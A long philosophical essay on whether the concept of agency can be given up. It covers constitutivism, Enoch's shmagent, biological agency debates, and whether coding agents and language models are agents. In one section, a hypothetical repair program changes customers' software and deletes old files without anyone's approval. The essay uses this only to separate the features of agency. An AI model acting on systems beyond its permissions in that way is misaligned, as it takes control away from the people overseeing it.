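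Constitutivists build on Kant's idea by arguing that some norms bind people because following them is part of what it is to be an agent. Korsgaard holds that to act is to constitute oneself, while Velleman holds that action aims at making oneself intelligible. *Inescapability and the Analysis of Agency* (Clark 2014) describes Velleman's strategy as Kantian because it is meant to explain how morality can be objective without a separate realm of moral facts.

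Constitutivists need to explain why people cannot avoid these norms by opting out of agency. Korsgaard answers that acting is our "plight", since even choosing not to act is an action. Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, defends constitutivism but rejects this explanation. He points out that people stop being agents whenever they fall asleep. They can leave agency intentionally only by acting, for example by taking a pill, but he argues that this doesn't make agency inescapable, any more than his office is inescapable because he has to do something in it, such as stand up, in order to leave.

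### Enoch's shmagent

In 2006 the philosopher David Enoch argued that constitutivism cannot succeed, whatever turns out to be essential to agency. His argument relies on a comparison with games. In Silverstein's example, advancing a rook may be the correct move in chess, but if the building is about to collapse, the player should get up and leave. The rules of chess give her a reason to move the rook only if she has a reason to play. Enoch thinks the same is true of agency:

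1. The norms of an activity give someone reasons only if they have a reason to take part in it.
2. Therefore, the norms of agency give someone reasons only if they have a reason to be an agent.
3. The norms of agency cannot supply that reason themselves.
4. Therefore, the norms of agency cannot be the source of all reasons for action.

Enoch imagines a "shmagent", who is very similar to an agent but lacks whatever is essential to agency. When constitutivists tell the shmagent that his movements are not actions, he replies, "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like." An eliminativist might hope to become like him, because he seems to have given up the standpoint of decision without losing much.

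Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. It has a wider "jurisdiction" than any other activity. Playing chess and getting up from the board are both actions, but getting up is not a chess move. Agency is also "closed" under reflection. A chess player can step outside the game to ask whether she should be playing, but asking whether to be an agent already exercises agency, because it is a request for reasons to do something.

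This means the shmagent has no position from which to challenge agency. If he really is asking why he should be an agent, he is already exchanging reasons with other people, so he is an agent. If he is completely indifferent to reasons, he is not asking for anything, and his words are no more of a challenge than a parrot's repetition of them. Ferrero accepts that people can lose their agency, and even decide to end it. But someone considering suicide is looking for reasons, and she will have to act on them if she goes ahead.

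Enoch then suggests that a person might take part in agency half-heartedly, without accepting its aims. People can play chess that way. Someone forced to play at gunpoint can make legal moves without caring about winning. But she is still exercising agency, because she is pretending to play in order to stay alive. Ferrero concludes that no one can escape agency by pretending to be an agent, since only agents can pretend.

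Silverstein thinks Ferrero is close to the truth but should stop calling agency inescapable. He distinguishes two situations in which the question "Why be an agent?" might arise. Agents often ask themselves versions of it, such as whether to have a general anaesthetic or a third martini. The norms of agency can answer them, and sometimes the answer is to stop being an agent for a while. Things that are not agents, however, cannot have reasons to become agents, because only something that can act for reasons has reasons to act. Korsgaard and Velleman deny that squirrels act for reasons, so it makes no sense to ask what reason a squirrel has to become an agent. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* also argues that agents can have reasons to act even if there is no reason to be an agent.

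Silverstein's defence depends on the claim that only things that can reason have reasons, a claim that Enoch sometimes seems to reject. The defence also concerns only the reflective kind of agency that adult humans have. On List and Pettit's definition, a squirrel is an agent even though it never asks what it has reason to do. Someone who lost the ability to deliberate might therefore still be an agent of a simpler kind.

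### Does this show that agents exist?

Even if Ferrero has answered Enoch, an eliminativist can still object. Ferrero argues that anyone who asks for reasons, gives them or pretends is an agent, but the eliminativist denies that anyone does these things in Ferrero's sense. This doesn't count against Ferrero's argument, because he aimed to show that norms can bind agents, not that agents exist.

Ferrero does discuss a similar limitation. In 1968 Barry Stroud argued that transcendental arguments cannot establish how things are from what people have to think. At most, they show that nobody could consistently conclude that a certain belief is both universal and false. Ferrero finds this quite a strong result for a supposedly modest argument, although he suspects the disagreement about its importance is a matter of temperament.

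Enoch thinks that showing someone to be inconsistent does not answer her argument. In *Shmagency Revisited* (2010), he imagines a philosopher who argues in a paper that writing papers is intellectually corrupting. She may be inconsistent, but other people who write papers still have to answer her argument. The same applies to an eliminativist who argues from premises that other people accept. If those premises imply that nothing is an agent, they have a problem even if she undermines her own position by pointing it out.

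A functional account of agency allows a simpler reply to someone who rejects the concept. On this account, she is an agent if she has states that play the roles of belief and desire. Psychologists can investigate whether she does, and their evidence would be just as good if people could easily stop thinking of themselves as agents.

In *Unbelievable Errors*, Bart Streumer (2017) defends a theory that he thinks nobody can believe. He argues that all normative judgements are false, including judgements about what people have reason to believe. If so, there is no reason to believe his theory. Anyone who believed it and understood this would have to believe something while also believing that there was no reason to, and Streumer thinks nobody can do that. He does not see this as an objection. As IAI's *What If There's Nothing You Should Do?* explains, a theory can be true when nobody believes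 it, so it can also be true when nobody can believe it. Streumer even thinks that people's inability to believe his theory makes it more likely to be true, because it undermines some objections to the theory.

Lillehammer and Möller (2015), in *We can believe the Error Theory*, find Streumer's claim that nobody can believe something while thinking there is no reason to believe it implausible. For example, a nervous passenger may believe that the plane will crash and admit that she has no reason to think so. Hyun and Sampson (2014), in *On Believing the Error Theory*, also reject Streumer's argument. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews asks what Streumer could be trying to do in his book. The reviewer argues that he cannot see himself as promoting an important truth, because believing that the theory is true is the same as believing the theory, which he says nobody can do.

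Eliminativism about agency should be easier to believe than Streumer's theory. Someone who sees rain through a window comes to believe that it is raining without doing anything to bring the belief about. She could therefore have beliefs, and good evidence for them, even if she were not an agent. But Streumer is right to separate whether a theory is true from whether people can believe it. If people could never stop regarding themselves as agents, that fact about human psychology could have an explanation that did not involve any agents.

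### Abolition, fiction and replacement

Philosophers who think that all moral judgements are false disagree about what to do next. According to IAI, some recommend giving up moral beliefs, others recommend giving them up but pretending to have them, and others recommend keeping them anyway. An eliminativist about agency faces similar choices, but advice seems useful only to someone who can follow it, so she may have to present her options as things that could happen to people and their language.

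People could stop talking about agents and actions altogether, but they would probably soon invent new words for the difference between jumping into a river and falling in.

An eliminativist could also treat agency as a useful fiction. It is true in Arthur Conan Doyle's stories that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street, although he never existed. Similarly, she could say that the dog chased the ball, and use the fiction to predict where the dog will go. This works well enough for dogs, but she would find it harder to treat her own agency as a fiction, because pretending is something agents do. She could reply that nobody has to pretend, as long as people go on talking in the same way. But if she "pretends" to decide to catch a train, packs a bag and catches it, it is hard to see how this differs from really deciding.

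Churchland was most interested in replacement. He imagined scientists discovering that the human brain can handle a far more powerful kind of language than any now spoken. They construct one whose sentences are neither true nor false, and within two generations everyone uses it. He also imagined implants that connect people's brains directly. About 200 million nerve fibres join the two halves of a brain, and Churchland estimated that together they can carry more than 200 million bits per second. Speech carries fewer than 500, so a similar link between two people could carry at least 400,000 times as much information. People might stop speaking, and libraries would hold recordings of neural activity instead of books.

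Churchland told these stories to weaken the impression that people could not think of themselves in any other way. Ferrero has that impression about agency. He argues that a real replacement would need its own versions of action, choice and autonomy, not just new names for them, and he thinks nobody can imagine what those versions would be like. The parody about vital spirit is a reason to be careful with this argument, because people in the seventeenth century could hardly imagine life without vital spirit either.

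But Churchland's stories are about replacing beliefs, and it is not clear that they also replace agency. He suggests that linked brains would be wonderful for hockey teams. A player with an implant could still score either by shooting or by tripping and accidentally knocking the puck in, and her teammates would still care which had happened. If their new concepts marked that difference and helped them decide whom to pass to, they would have something very like a revised concept of agency.

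### Four verdicts

Someone can coherently stop believing in agents. Her position is easiest to defend if she denies only a demanding kind of agency, because she can then still explain how she came to deny it. But her view could still be a bad one, and Lycan's comparison suggests that most people should be more confident that they have made tea than that any argument for eliminativism is sound.

The word "agent" is even easier to give up, and with enough effort people could give up most related words too. But if they used new words to distinguish jumping from falling, they would have kept much of the concept.

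One can also coherently leave agents out of explanations. Nobody has yet done so for everything people do, and Churchland could only sketch what such an explanation would look like.

The standpoint of decision is different, because nobody can give it up and still decide what to do. Ferrero describes someone who discovers that she has no reason to be an agent. She ought to stop, but any step she took towards stopping would be another action. She could fall asleep or take a pill, but as long as she was awake and wondering what to do, she would still be exercising her agency. An eliminativist can at most believe that there are no agents while continuing to make decisions, much as astronomers know that the Earth turns but still see the sun go down.

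## Can a science do without the word "agent"?

Biologists and computer scientists could drop the concept of agency from their work and still make decisions and promises, just as a botanist can keep the word "weed" out of her research and still pull up weeds in her garden. Local elimination of this kind is not self-defeating. Its supporters only have to show that one field would be better off without the concept, not that nobody ever acts.

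### Organisms as agents

Some biologists now describe all organisms, including plants and bacteria, as agents. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), the biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek and the philosopher Denis Walsh defined agency in 2022 as a living system's capacity to "participate in its own persistence, maintenance, and function" by regulating itself in response to the conditions it encounters. They think this idea can fill gaps in explanations that focus on genes.

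DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) argue in *Biological agency* that biology leaves nothing for the concept of agency to explain. Biologists ask how a trait works and why organisms have it. They answer the first question by describing mechanisms in the body and its development, and the second by appealing to natural selection.

To understand how a wound heals, for example, biologists study how signalling molecules control clotting, inflammation and the growth of new skin. Natural selection then explains why these processes are so well adjusted to one another. Saying that the wound heals because the body has the goal of healing it does not help anyone predict when healing will go wrong, or find out why.

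Another problem is that the same behaviour fits many goals. Animals reliably die, from many starting points and despite many disturbances, but nobody thinks death is their goal. Male antechinuses, small marsupials, mate so frantically in the breeding season that they die soon afterwards. DiFrisco and Gawne say that biologists can find out whether this seemingly self-destructive behaviour is adaptive only by checking whether males that behave this way have more offspring, and that the explanation is then natural selection.

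Sultan and her colleagues also say that an organism as a whole regulates its parts. DiFrisco and Gawne ask how anyone could test this. An experimenter can change one protein in a yeast cell and watch what happens, but she cannot change the whole cell while leaving all its parts unchanged. But DiFrisco and Gawne accept that a property of a whole cell, such as its voltage, can affect the proteins in it. If researchers could measure an organism's current goal, they could test its effects in the same way.

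DiFrisco and Gawne doubt that researchers can do this, except with creatures that can report on their own mental states. That seems too strict, because the outcome devaluation experiments can show whether a rat is pressing a lever to get food or only from habit, without any report from the rat. Natural selection explains why rats eat, but not whether a particular rat is pressing the lever for food or from habit. These experiments don't imply that bacteria have goals too.

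DiFrisco and Gawne also reject the argument that agency must come in degrees because it evolved gradually. Birds' ability to fly evolved gradually from abilities that wingless dinosaurs used for other things, and saying that those dinosaurs could already fly a little does not help explain it. In the same way, attributing a small amount of agency to bacteria does not explain how human agency evolved.

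They propose a local elimination. They would keep the concept of agency for humans, and possibly for other animals with complex brains, such as primates, but remove it from the rest of biology.

### Is agency an explanation or something to explain?

In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that they have misunderstood what the concept is for. He sees agency as something for biologists to explain, not a rival to their explanations. One could also ask what photosynthesis explains that light-absorbing molecules and the movement of electrons do not, but biologists still need a word for the process these make up.

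Ball also points out that natural selection explains little about particular events. It explains why hares run from foxes, but not why one hare turned left, which depends on how close the fox was, how tired the hare was and what the ground was like. Ball hopes a theory of agency would describe how organisms combine such information and choose between conflicting goals. Sultan told Quanta Magazine that her view involves only physical processes and that researchers can test it.

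This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that finding a mechanism for something shows it isn't real. But DiFrisco and Gawne can still ask whether foxes and bacteria have enough in common for one theory to cover both. "Photosynthesis" is useful partly because plants and algae capture light in similar ways. "Agency" may be a less reliable guide to such similarities, as one of Ball's examples suggests. He says that a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, pursues a bacterium just as a fox pursues a hare. But phages cannot propel themselves and mostly drift until they bump into a bacterium. A white blood cell, which does crawl after bacteria, would have been a better example.

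Some defenders of agency are cautious about the concept. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell and his colleague Henry Potter have criticised exaggerated claims about agency and think biologists still need a proper theory of it. Potter suggests starting with ways to measure its different dimensions. Samir Okasha thinks "agency" is often just a fancy synonym for plasticity, the ability to respond differently in different conditions, which biologists have always studied.

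Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, take a middle position. They separate whether something could have goals from whether it is useful to explain it in terms of goals. To answer the first question, they imagine moving the thing to another place in its normal environment. Most organisms would survive and reproduce, and so would a colony of honey bees, which is why beekeepers can move hives. A heart would not, because it works only when connected to the rest of the body in a particular way. It is therefore a poor candidate for having goals of its own.

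Yet "the heart is for pumping blood" is a useful explanation. A full account of the mechanism would fill a book on fluids, muscles and nerves. Bourrat and Barron think talk of goals is shorthand that biologists could in principle replace, but that it saves effort and suggests hypotheses. It can also mislead. Biologists once thought worker bees existed to serve their queen, which hid how much the workers collectively control her.

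On this view, the concept of agency could be worth keeping even if it fails the stricter test in Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, which requires an account of agency to show where agency fits among causes and that explanations cannot do without it. Bourrat and Barron's shorthand fails the second requirement, but so do many abbreviations that scientists have good reason to keep.

### Two proposals for AI research

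AI researchers face almost the opposite problem, because they use the word "agent" constantly and for very different things. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) compares two papers from the same conference. In one, the "agents" were language models that worked together on medical decisions. In the other, they were programs that learned tasks such as hide and seek by trial and error. Tests of AI agents also measure different abilities, depending on what their designers think an agent is, so the results are hard to compare. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings warned in 1995 that "agent" might become a "noise term".

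Despite the title of the paper, Bent wants to redefine the word, not abandon it. To count as an agent, a system must

- change its environment in a lasting and measurable way;
- pursue goals by planning and carrying out several steps, and adapt them to the environment;
- keep track of the state of its environment from one interaction to the next.

Systems that meet the threshold for being agents still differ in how well they deal with their environment, how much they learn, how autonomous they are, how complex their goals are, and how well they coordinate their actions over time. Bent calls the overall degree "agenticness" and leaves the word "agency" to philosophers and social scientists.

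A redefinition can reduce confusion only if other people adopt it, and Bent's may be too narrow for that. Programs that learn a direct response to each situation and never plan fail the second condition, although researchers have called such programs agents for decades. Bent's redefinition could also add to the confusion, because Bent describes a proposal by Richard Whitt that already uses "agenticity" for a system's ability to achieve complex goals with little supervision, and "agentiality" for how far it has permission to represent its user. The second term goes back to another old meaning of "agent", someone who acts on another person's behalf.

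Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, propose replacing the concept of an agent as a guide to building AI. They call a system "agentic" if it gives the impression of pursuing goals by itself, and "agential" if it really is autonomous and produces and maintains itself. They think only living organisms are agential at present. A language model works by multiplying large arrays of numbers, and in their view words like "belief" and "goal" are only interpretations of this process that add no mathematical detail. They want researchers to pay more attention to the behaviour of whole systems, to models of the world, and to materials that compute through their physical properties.

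Gardner and Baulin disagree with DiFrisco and Gawne about bacteria, even though both pairs want a science to rely less on the concept of agency. Gardner and Baulin hold that living things, including bacteria, are the only real agents, whereas DiFrisco and Gawne hold that agency belongs to psychology and that most living things do not have it.

Their most practical argument concerns active inference, a theory on which agents act to minimise surprise. Engineers who follow it build explicit "beliefs" and "preferences" into a system, but Gardner and Baulin point out that it can be more efficient to let the system learn what to do without these parts. If so, engineers should not assume that an intelligent system needs a component for each word people use to describe minds. It could still be useful to describe the finished system as having goals, just as forecasters need the word "storm" even though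 no engineer would build a storm component into a weather model.

Gardner and Baulin also took the lack of artificial general intelligence as a reason to question the agent framework. This argument was never strong, because other frameworks had not produced general intelligence either, and it is weaker now because AI agents have become much more capable since then.

### Is agency a natural kind?

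A natural kind, such as gold, is a category that reflects how the world is and not only what people care about. In a post on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality, SJ_Beard argues that agency is not a natural kind, because it has no clear boundary and is not a single clear property that everything has to some extent.

Beard's argument is modeled on Derek Parfit's account of personal identity. Suppose a club stops meeting, and years later some of its members start one with the same name and rules. Someone who knows all this can still ask whether it is the same club, but the answer would tell them nothing more about what happened. Parfit thought the same of personal identity, because whether someone is the same person as before consists in other facts, such as how their memories and intentions are connected over time. Beard thinks questions about a system's agency are likewise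 questions about how it makes decisions and carries them out.

This is a form of reductionism, and Beard does not want to eliminate the concept. The worry is that people who treat agents as a natural kind also assume that there is an ideal agent, which always maximises a single measure of value called utility, and that advanced AI will come to resemble it. One argument for this assumption is that anyone with different preferences is open to exploitation. Suppose a woman would rather be a writer on a good salary than on a slightly lower one, but has no preference between either writing job and being a lawyer. If she accepts any job that doesn't seem worse than her current one, she might go from the better-paid writing job to law, and then to the worse-paid writing job, which she likes less than the one she started with.

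Beard replies that she can avoid this by refusing to swap unless the new career is definitely better. She never has to rank writing against law, so she does not need a single measure of value. This undermines one argument about what agents must be like, but not the concept of agency itself. Several commenters pointed out that people can talk about agents without assuming that agents maximise utility.

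Another objection was that the argument might also count against concepts that biologists have no wish to abandon. On a view associated with Quine, a natural kind is roughly a category that is useful in science, and one commenter thought that agency is as useful as many other concepts in biology. Species, for example, often have unclear boundaries, and biologists define them in several ways, but few would give up the concept. Beard agreed that failing to be a natural kind is not a fault, and even suspected that "natural kind" is not a natural kind.

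Beard's more lasting point is that it can be risky to carry a summary from one kind of case to another. When people learn that a neighbour wants something, they can often guess how she will try to get it, because they know what people are like. The same guesses may be wrong about an AI system. Unlike most things, AI systems may also be affected by how people describe them. Beard says that the physicist Leo Szilard told workers on the atomic bomb to treat enriched uranium like a mule that was about to kick them, which made them more careful without changing the uranium. But if people describe AI systems as single-minded pursuers of goals, developers may train systems on those descriptions and make them more single-minded.

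### Banning the word

It is often hard to tell whether people who disagree about agency disagree about anything else. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers describes a way to find out, which he calls the method of elimination:

1. Ban the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence without it that the two sides still disagree about, and that is part of the original dispute.
3. If there is one, they disagree about more than words. If there isn't, the dispute is probably verbal.

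If two people disagree about whether a man is a murderer, they will probably still disagree about whether he stabbed the victim after they stop using the word "murderer". Two astronomers who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may agree about its size, its orbit and everything near it. Chalmers gives a rough test of whether a remaining disagreement is part of the original dispute, which is whether settling it either way would lead reasonable people to agree about the original sentence too.

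The method helps with the dispute between Ball and his opponents. If both sides avoid the word "agency", they agree that natural selection made hares inclined to flee and that physical mechanisms determine which way a hare turns. But they probably still disagree about whether mammals and bacteria share general principles of goal-setting that biologists do not already know. Only research on organisms can answer that question.

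### "This program is an agent"

Suppose two researchers are discussing a program that repairs faults in a company's software. One says, "This program is an agent," and the other disagrees. They ban the words "agent", "agency" and "agentic", and try these sentences instead.

| Feature | Sentence without "agent" | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | If one way of repairing a fault fails, the program tries others until the fault is gone. | Block the first repair. |
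| Planning | It works out several steps in advance and revises them when something changes. | Make an early step fail. |
| Initiative | It starts work when a fault appears, without a request. | Introduce a fault and say nothing. |
| Effects | It changes the software that customers use without anyone's approval. | Look at its permissions and the record of changes. |

The researchers may find that one of them thought an engineer had to start the program each time. If so, they can check whether that is true, and they may then agree about the original sentence.

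They may instead agree about all four sentences and still disagree about whether the program is an agent. Chalmers suggests giving each meaning its own label. They could use "agent<sub>1</sub>" for anything that pursues goals flexibly, and "agent<sub>2</sub>" for something that pursues them flexibly because of beliefs and intentions. They agree that the program is an agent<sub>1</sub>. If they disagree about whether it is an agent<sub>2</sub>, they can ban "belief" as well and ask, for example, whether the program uses what it learned from one fault to repair a very different one.

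Researchers who disagree about whether a program is an agent may, if they stop using the word, eventually have no other words for stating their disagreement. In a language whose only moral word was "good", people who banned it could no longer state their moral disagreements, but they would still have them. Chalmers thinks this happens in English only with especially basic concepts. Nagel, who treated action as a basic category, could say that action is one of these concepts, and that the researchers still have a real disagreement about whether the program does anything or things merely happen in it. Reductionists cannot say this, because they think facts about agents consist in other facts.

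For many purposes, the four sentences are better than the original. A manager who wants to know whether the program could break customers' software overnight will learn more from the sentences about initiative and effects than from hearing that it is an agent.

Sometimes, though, the word itself matters. Chalmers cites laws and contracts, where people may have to settle what counts as "murder" or "marriage". If a contract makes a company liable for its "agents", the company's lawyers cannot ban the word. And if agency is partly a status that people give one another, as Timaite and Castelle believe, a list of the program's abilities leaves that status out.

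The list also leaves out how the features are related. All four sentences could be true of a program that plans repairs only when asked, but sends a report every morning without being asked and deletes old files without approval. Its initiative and most of its effects would have nothing to do with its plans. The researchers could add a fifth sentence saying that their own program starts work, plans and makes changes to bring about the same result. If this is true, an engineer who stops the program from editing one file should expect it to plan a different repair, then start and carry it out without being asked, which the other four sentences do not imply.

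With the fifth sentence, the researchers can describe their program fully without the word "agent". The word is still useful if it helps them predict what other programs will do. Dung's claim that agency has its own explanatory role is most plausible if the features usually occur together. Suppose that, out of 100 programs, 50 plan and 50 start work without a request. If 40 programs do both, learning that a program plans raises the chance from 50% to 80% that it starts work without a request. If only 25 do both, the chance stays at 50%.

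Crook's work suggests that this is less likely for AI systems than for animals. Developers could, for example, build a system that makes excellent plans for its user but has no goals of its own. *Decomposing Agency* calls "agent" a slippery concept that still seems useful informally. The more often developers separate planning from goals and initiative, the less anyone will be able to infer about a new program from the label "agent".

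## Are today's advanced AI systems agents on these accounts?

Language models with tools now work on software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. In a paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton count these coding agents among the most commercially mature AI agents.

On Dennett's view, such a system is a good candidate for an agent, because nobody could work out its next step from the billions of numbers in the model, but an engineer who knows which fault it is repairing can often guess. Dung's account takes longer to apply but gives a more detailed description.

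### A profile of a coding agent

Dung wrote that language models "without augmentation" lack autonomy and efficacy. The ChatGPT he described did nothing until someone typed a prompt, and then only produced text. The table compares that kind of chatbot with a coding agent in late 2026, using the same illustrative scale as before, from 0 (none) to 3 (high).

| Dimension | Chatbot without tools | Coding agent | Main difference |
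|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | 1 | 2 or 3 | It tries another method when one fails |
| Autonomy | 0 | 1 | It continues for hours after one instruction |
| Efficacy | 0 | 1 or 2 | It edits files and runs programs itself |
| Planning | 1 | 2 | It keeps notes and revises its plans |
| Intentionality | Unclear | Unclear | There is little evidence either way |

Chai and Railton say that current AI agents have goals that guide their decisions, and that they form, simulate and evaluate plans. That sounds like a high level of goal-directedness, which requires a system to represent outcomes and how good they are. Arghal and colleagues provided some support for this in 2026 experiments. They found the approximate location of the goal in a model's internal activity, but could not show that the model used this information.

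Engineers could look for better evidence with a version of the outcome devaluation experiment. Suppose a coding agent is halfway through fixing a feature when it reads, in an unrelated file, that the company will delete the feature tomorrow. If it stops and asks whether to continue, before anything has gone wrong, it probably represents what the fix is for. If it carries on, it may have learned only that fixing faults tends to bring reward.

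The agent has some autonomy, because a person starts it once and it then decides each step itself. In Chai and Railton's example, an agent asked to buy a cinema ticket might check what is showing, read reviews, consider the person's tastes and buy the ticket. Dung's high level of autonomy also requires a system to learn and to develop goals its designer did not give it. A language model learns a lot in training, but its parameters normally stay fixed while it works, so most of what it learns during a task goes into its notes. Its new goals are mostly steps towards the goal it was given.

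Efficacy has changed most. Dung gives a low score to systems that act only in a virtual environment, such as a video game. A company's payment software is also digital, but a mistake in it can leave people without their wages, so the score depends partly on whether digital effects count in full. It also depends on permissions. The same model has no efficacy in a chat window and a good deal with access to the company's servers, so the profile describes the model together with its tools.

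Planning over a whole day is difficult because mistakes accumulate. Barandiaran and Almendros give the example of a system that follows a cake recipe with 98% accuracy and still ends up with eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If a system gets each step right with probability 0.98 and never corrects a mistake, its chance of completing 50 steps without an error is 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 36%. For 200 steps, it is less than 2%. A system that finishes long tasks must therefore make far fewer mistakes than this or correct many of them.

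Notes also help. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and uses written instructions and photographs to pursue his plans. They doubted that language models could develop complex plans, but current coding agents do. A score of 2 still seems right, because people can plan years ahead.

Intentionality is the hardest dimension to score, because Dung ties it to having beliefs and the ability to reflect on one's reasons. A coding agent can explain why it chose one repair over another, but the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats such self-reports as weak evidence that a model can monitor its own thinking. It adds that there is little evidence about what difference tools, memory and action make.

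A healthy adult human dominates the coding agent on these scores. The scores don't rank the dog against the coding agent, because the dog is ahead on autonomy and efficacy but behind on planning. Whether the coding agent has more agency than a bacterium depends on its efficacy. If it scores 2, it at least matches the bacterium on every dimension and is ahead on some, but if it scores 1, neither dominates. Most clearly, adding tools to a language model gives it more agency, as long as this doesn't lower its scores on the other dimensions.

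### The model, the thread or the character

"The coding agent" could refer to several things, since many copies of a model can run at once, each on a different task, and a single task may move between computers.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers considers what people are talking to when they use a chatbot. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, summarises Chalmers's reasons for rejecting three answers. The first is the model itself, which is only a set of numbers that do nothing until a computer uses them. The second is a particular piece of hardware, but it handles many users' conversations at once, and a conversation can move to another machine without anyone noticing. The third is a "virtual instance", a running copy of the model that several machines implement over time. But a company can switch to a different model in the middle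 of a conversation, and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing.

Chalmers prefers what he calls a thread, a series of processing steps that each inherit the record of the conversation so far. He compares this with the television series *Severance*, in which a person has one set of memories at work and another at home. Threads are spread over many machines, but that does not make them unreal. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares them to an online shopping cart, which also runs on computers around the world, yet customers can put a book in it and find it there later.

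The coding agent's profile depends on which candidate we assess. A machine that handles only one step of a task does not plan for a whole day, but the thread does, because each step takes account of the earlier ones. If the thread is the candidate, its notes and the record of its work are part of what makes it an agent.

Congdon is not sure that threads are unified either. Someone could in principle alternate between two companies' models at every word, and Congdon expects the text would still make sense, though he has not tried it. He concludes that if threads exist at all, they exist only at the scale of single words. But the example could support the opposite conclusion. A company can pursue the same policy for decades while its staff change, and people usually attribute that policy to the company rather than to any employee.

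Another candidate is the character that the model plays, such as a helpful assistant. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks such characters are illusions. Data centres in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas may process successive steps of the same conversation, with only a written record connecting them. That record does not make the steps the work of one lasting character, just as sharing a patient's notes does not make two doctors the same person.

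In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) reply that the new doctor *would* continue the old one's mental life if he had exactly the same memories and dispositions, as two copies of the same model do. They admit that this does not cover conversations that move between different models. Their main answer is that the character emerges in the conversation, as the user and the model each anticipate what the other will do, and is not inside any model, where Birch looks for it. They think the character is a real pattern in Dennett's sense, because people can predict the conversation much more efficiently by attributing beliefs and desires to it.

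Keeling and Street also explain why this does not give every imaginary person a mind. When Roberta and Callum play a ruthless queen and a talkative bard in a game of Dungeons and Dragons, an observer could predict the game from what the characters want. But there is a simpler explanation that involves only two minds, Roberta's and Callum's. Keeling and Street reject the parallel explanation for chatbots, in which the model has a mind and the character does not.

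Even if this account is right about chatbots, it fits a coding agent less well. An engineer who sets a task in the morning and returns in the evening has done very little to sustain a character. The thread is a better candidate for what did the work, although any character it plays may still affect its behavior. Congdon points out that a model's apparent beliefs can reverse immediately if someone tells it to act as a villain. To predict what a thread will do next, an engineer must therefore know which instructions it has read.

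### Beliefs and desires

Hattiangadi denies that current language models are agents in any meaningful sense. According to Facal, she argued at the May 2026 symposium that they have no beliefs, desires or intentions and are sophisticated statistical systems that reproduce patterns in linguistic data. People naturally interpret behaviour in terms of intentions, but she thinks it is a mistake to treat behaviour that resembles an agent's as evidence of agency. She also questioned the common assumption that greater intelligence would automatically produce agency.

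A good reason for this caution is that language models learn from text written by people with beliefs and desires. A system that had learned only to continue such text would also produce sentences like "I think the fault is in the payment module", whether or not it thought anything. Such sentences are therefore much weaker evidence of beliefs and desires when they come from a language model than when they come from a person.

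But a coding agent also acts on what it finds. If it says the fault is in the payment module, opens that file, finds nothing wrong and then looks elsewhere, something in it has registered the result and changed what it does. *Still “Talking About Large Language Models”* (2024) contrasts this kind of system with a simple chatbot, which cannot check whether a pot is full of water. The paper argues that as engineers add cameras, web access and the ability to run programs, "the need for caution in using the word 'belief' gradually lessens", because people mostly use the word to explain creatures that act on what they find out.

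Whether a state of this kind is a belief depends on what beliefs are. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers several theories and argues that many of them allow language agents, which combine a language model with stored plans and memories, to have beliefs and desires. On Jerry Fodor's theory, beliefs are sentence-like representations that play the right part in causing behaviour, and a language agent's memories are literally sentences. Language agents can also have beliefs on theories that treat beliefs as dispositions to behave and think in certain ways. The main exception is psychofunctionalism, which defines belief by its role in the scientific psychology of humans, because a language agent's internal workings may be too different from a human's.

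In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein are more hesitant about the link with action because they find the evidence that language models have stable dispositions to promote goals suggestive but not decisive. Hattiangadi can therefore accept that a model represents much about the world and still doubt that it wants anything.

Her description of models as statistical systems is weaker support for her conclusion. A brain can also be described as electrical signals without mentioning beliefs, and functionalists do not conclude that people have no beliefs. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines arguments meant to debunk machine minds and finds none of them decisive. It defends the modest position that people's ordinary practice gives some reason to attribute undemanding states such as beliefs and desires, but that attributing consciousness requires much more caution.

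Intuition may also be a poor guide. John Searle imagined a man in a room who follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols without understanding any Chinese. Barandiaran and Almendros, who deny that language models are agents, estimate that a person would need about 500 million years of 40-hour weeks to do the arithmetic for one short summary by GPT-3. They warn that intuitions about the man in the room may not hold at that scale.

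In 2025 the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defended a far stronger view, that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent on a par with humans. Most philosophers of AI start from a theory of mind or from facts about how the models work. Cappelen and Dever start from what they regard as simple observations:

1. ChatGPT understands and answers questions, such as what the capital of France is.
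2. Anything that answers questions performs actions, and anything that performs actions has intentions and goals.
3. Therefore, ChatGPT performs actions and has intentions and goals.

They similarly infer knowledge from answering, belief from knowledge, and reasoning from goals. They also reply to critics who point to the models' strange mistakes. Young children give irrelevant answers and make things up, and adults remember events that never happened, but nobody infers from this that children or adults lack minds.

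The argument depends on what "answers" means in premise 1. A pocket calculator answers arithmetic questions in an undemanding sense, but premise 2 is false of such answers. Premise 2 is true if an answer is something a speaker intends, but Hattiangadi will say that nobody has observed ChatGPT answering in that sense. Cappelen and Dever can reply, as Lycan does about Granny's beer, that the ordinary observation is more certain than any theory that conflicts with it. But almost everyone agrees that people want drinks, whereas philosophers who know exactly what ChatGPT produces still disagree about whether it answers anyone.

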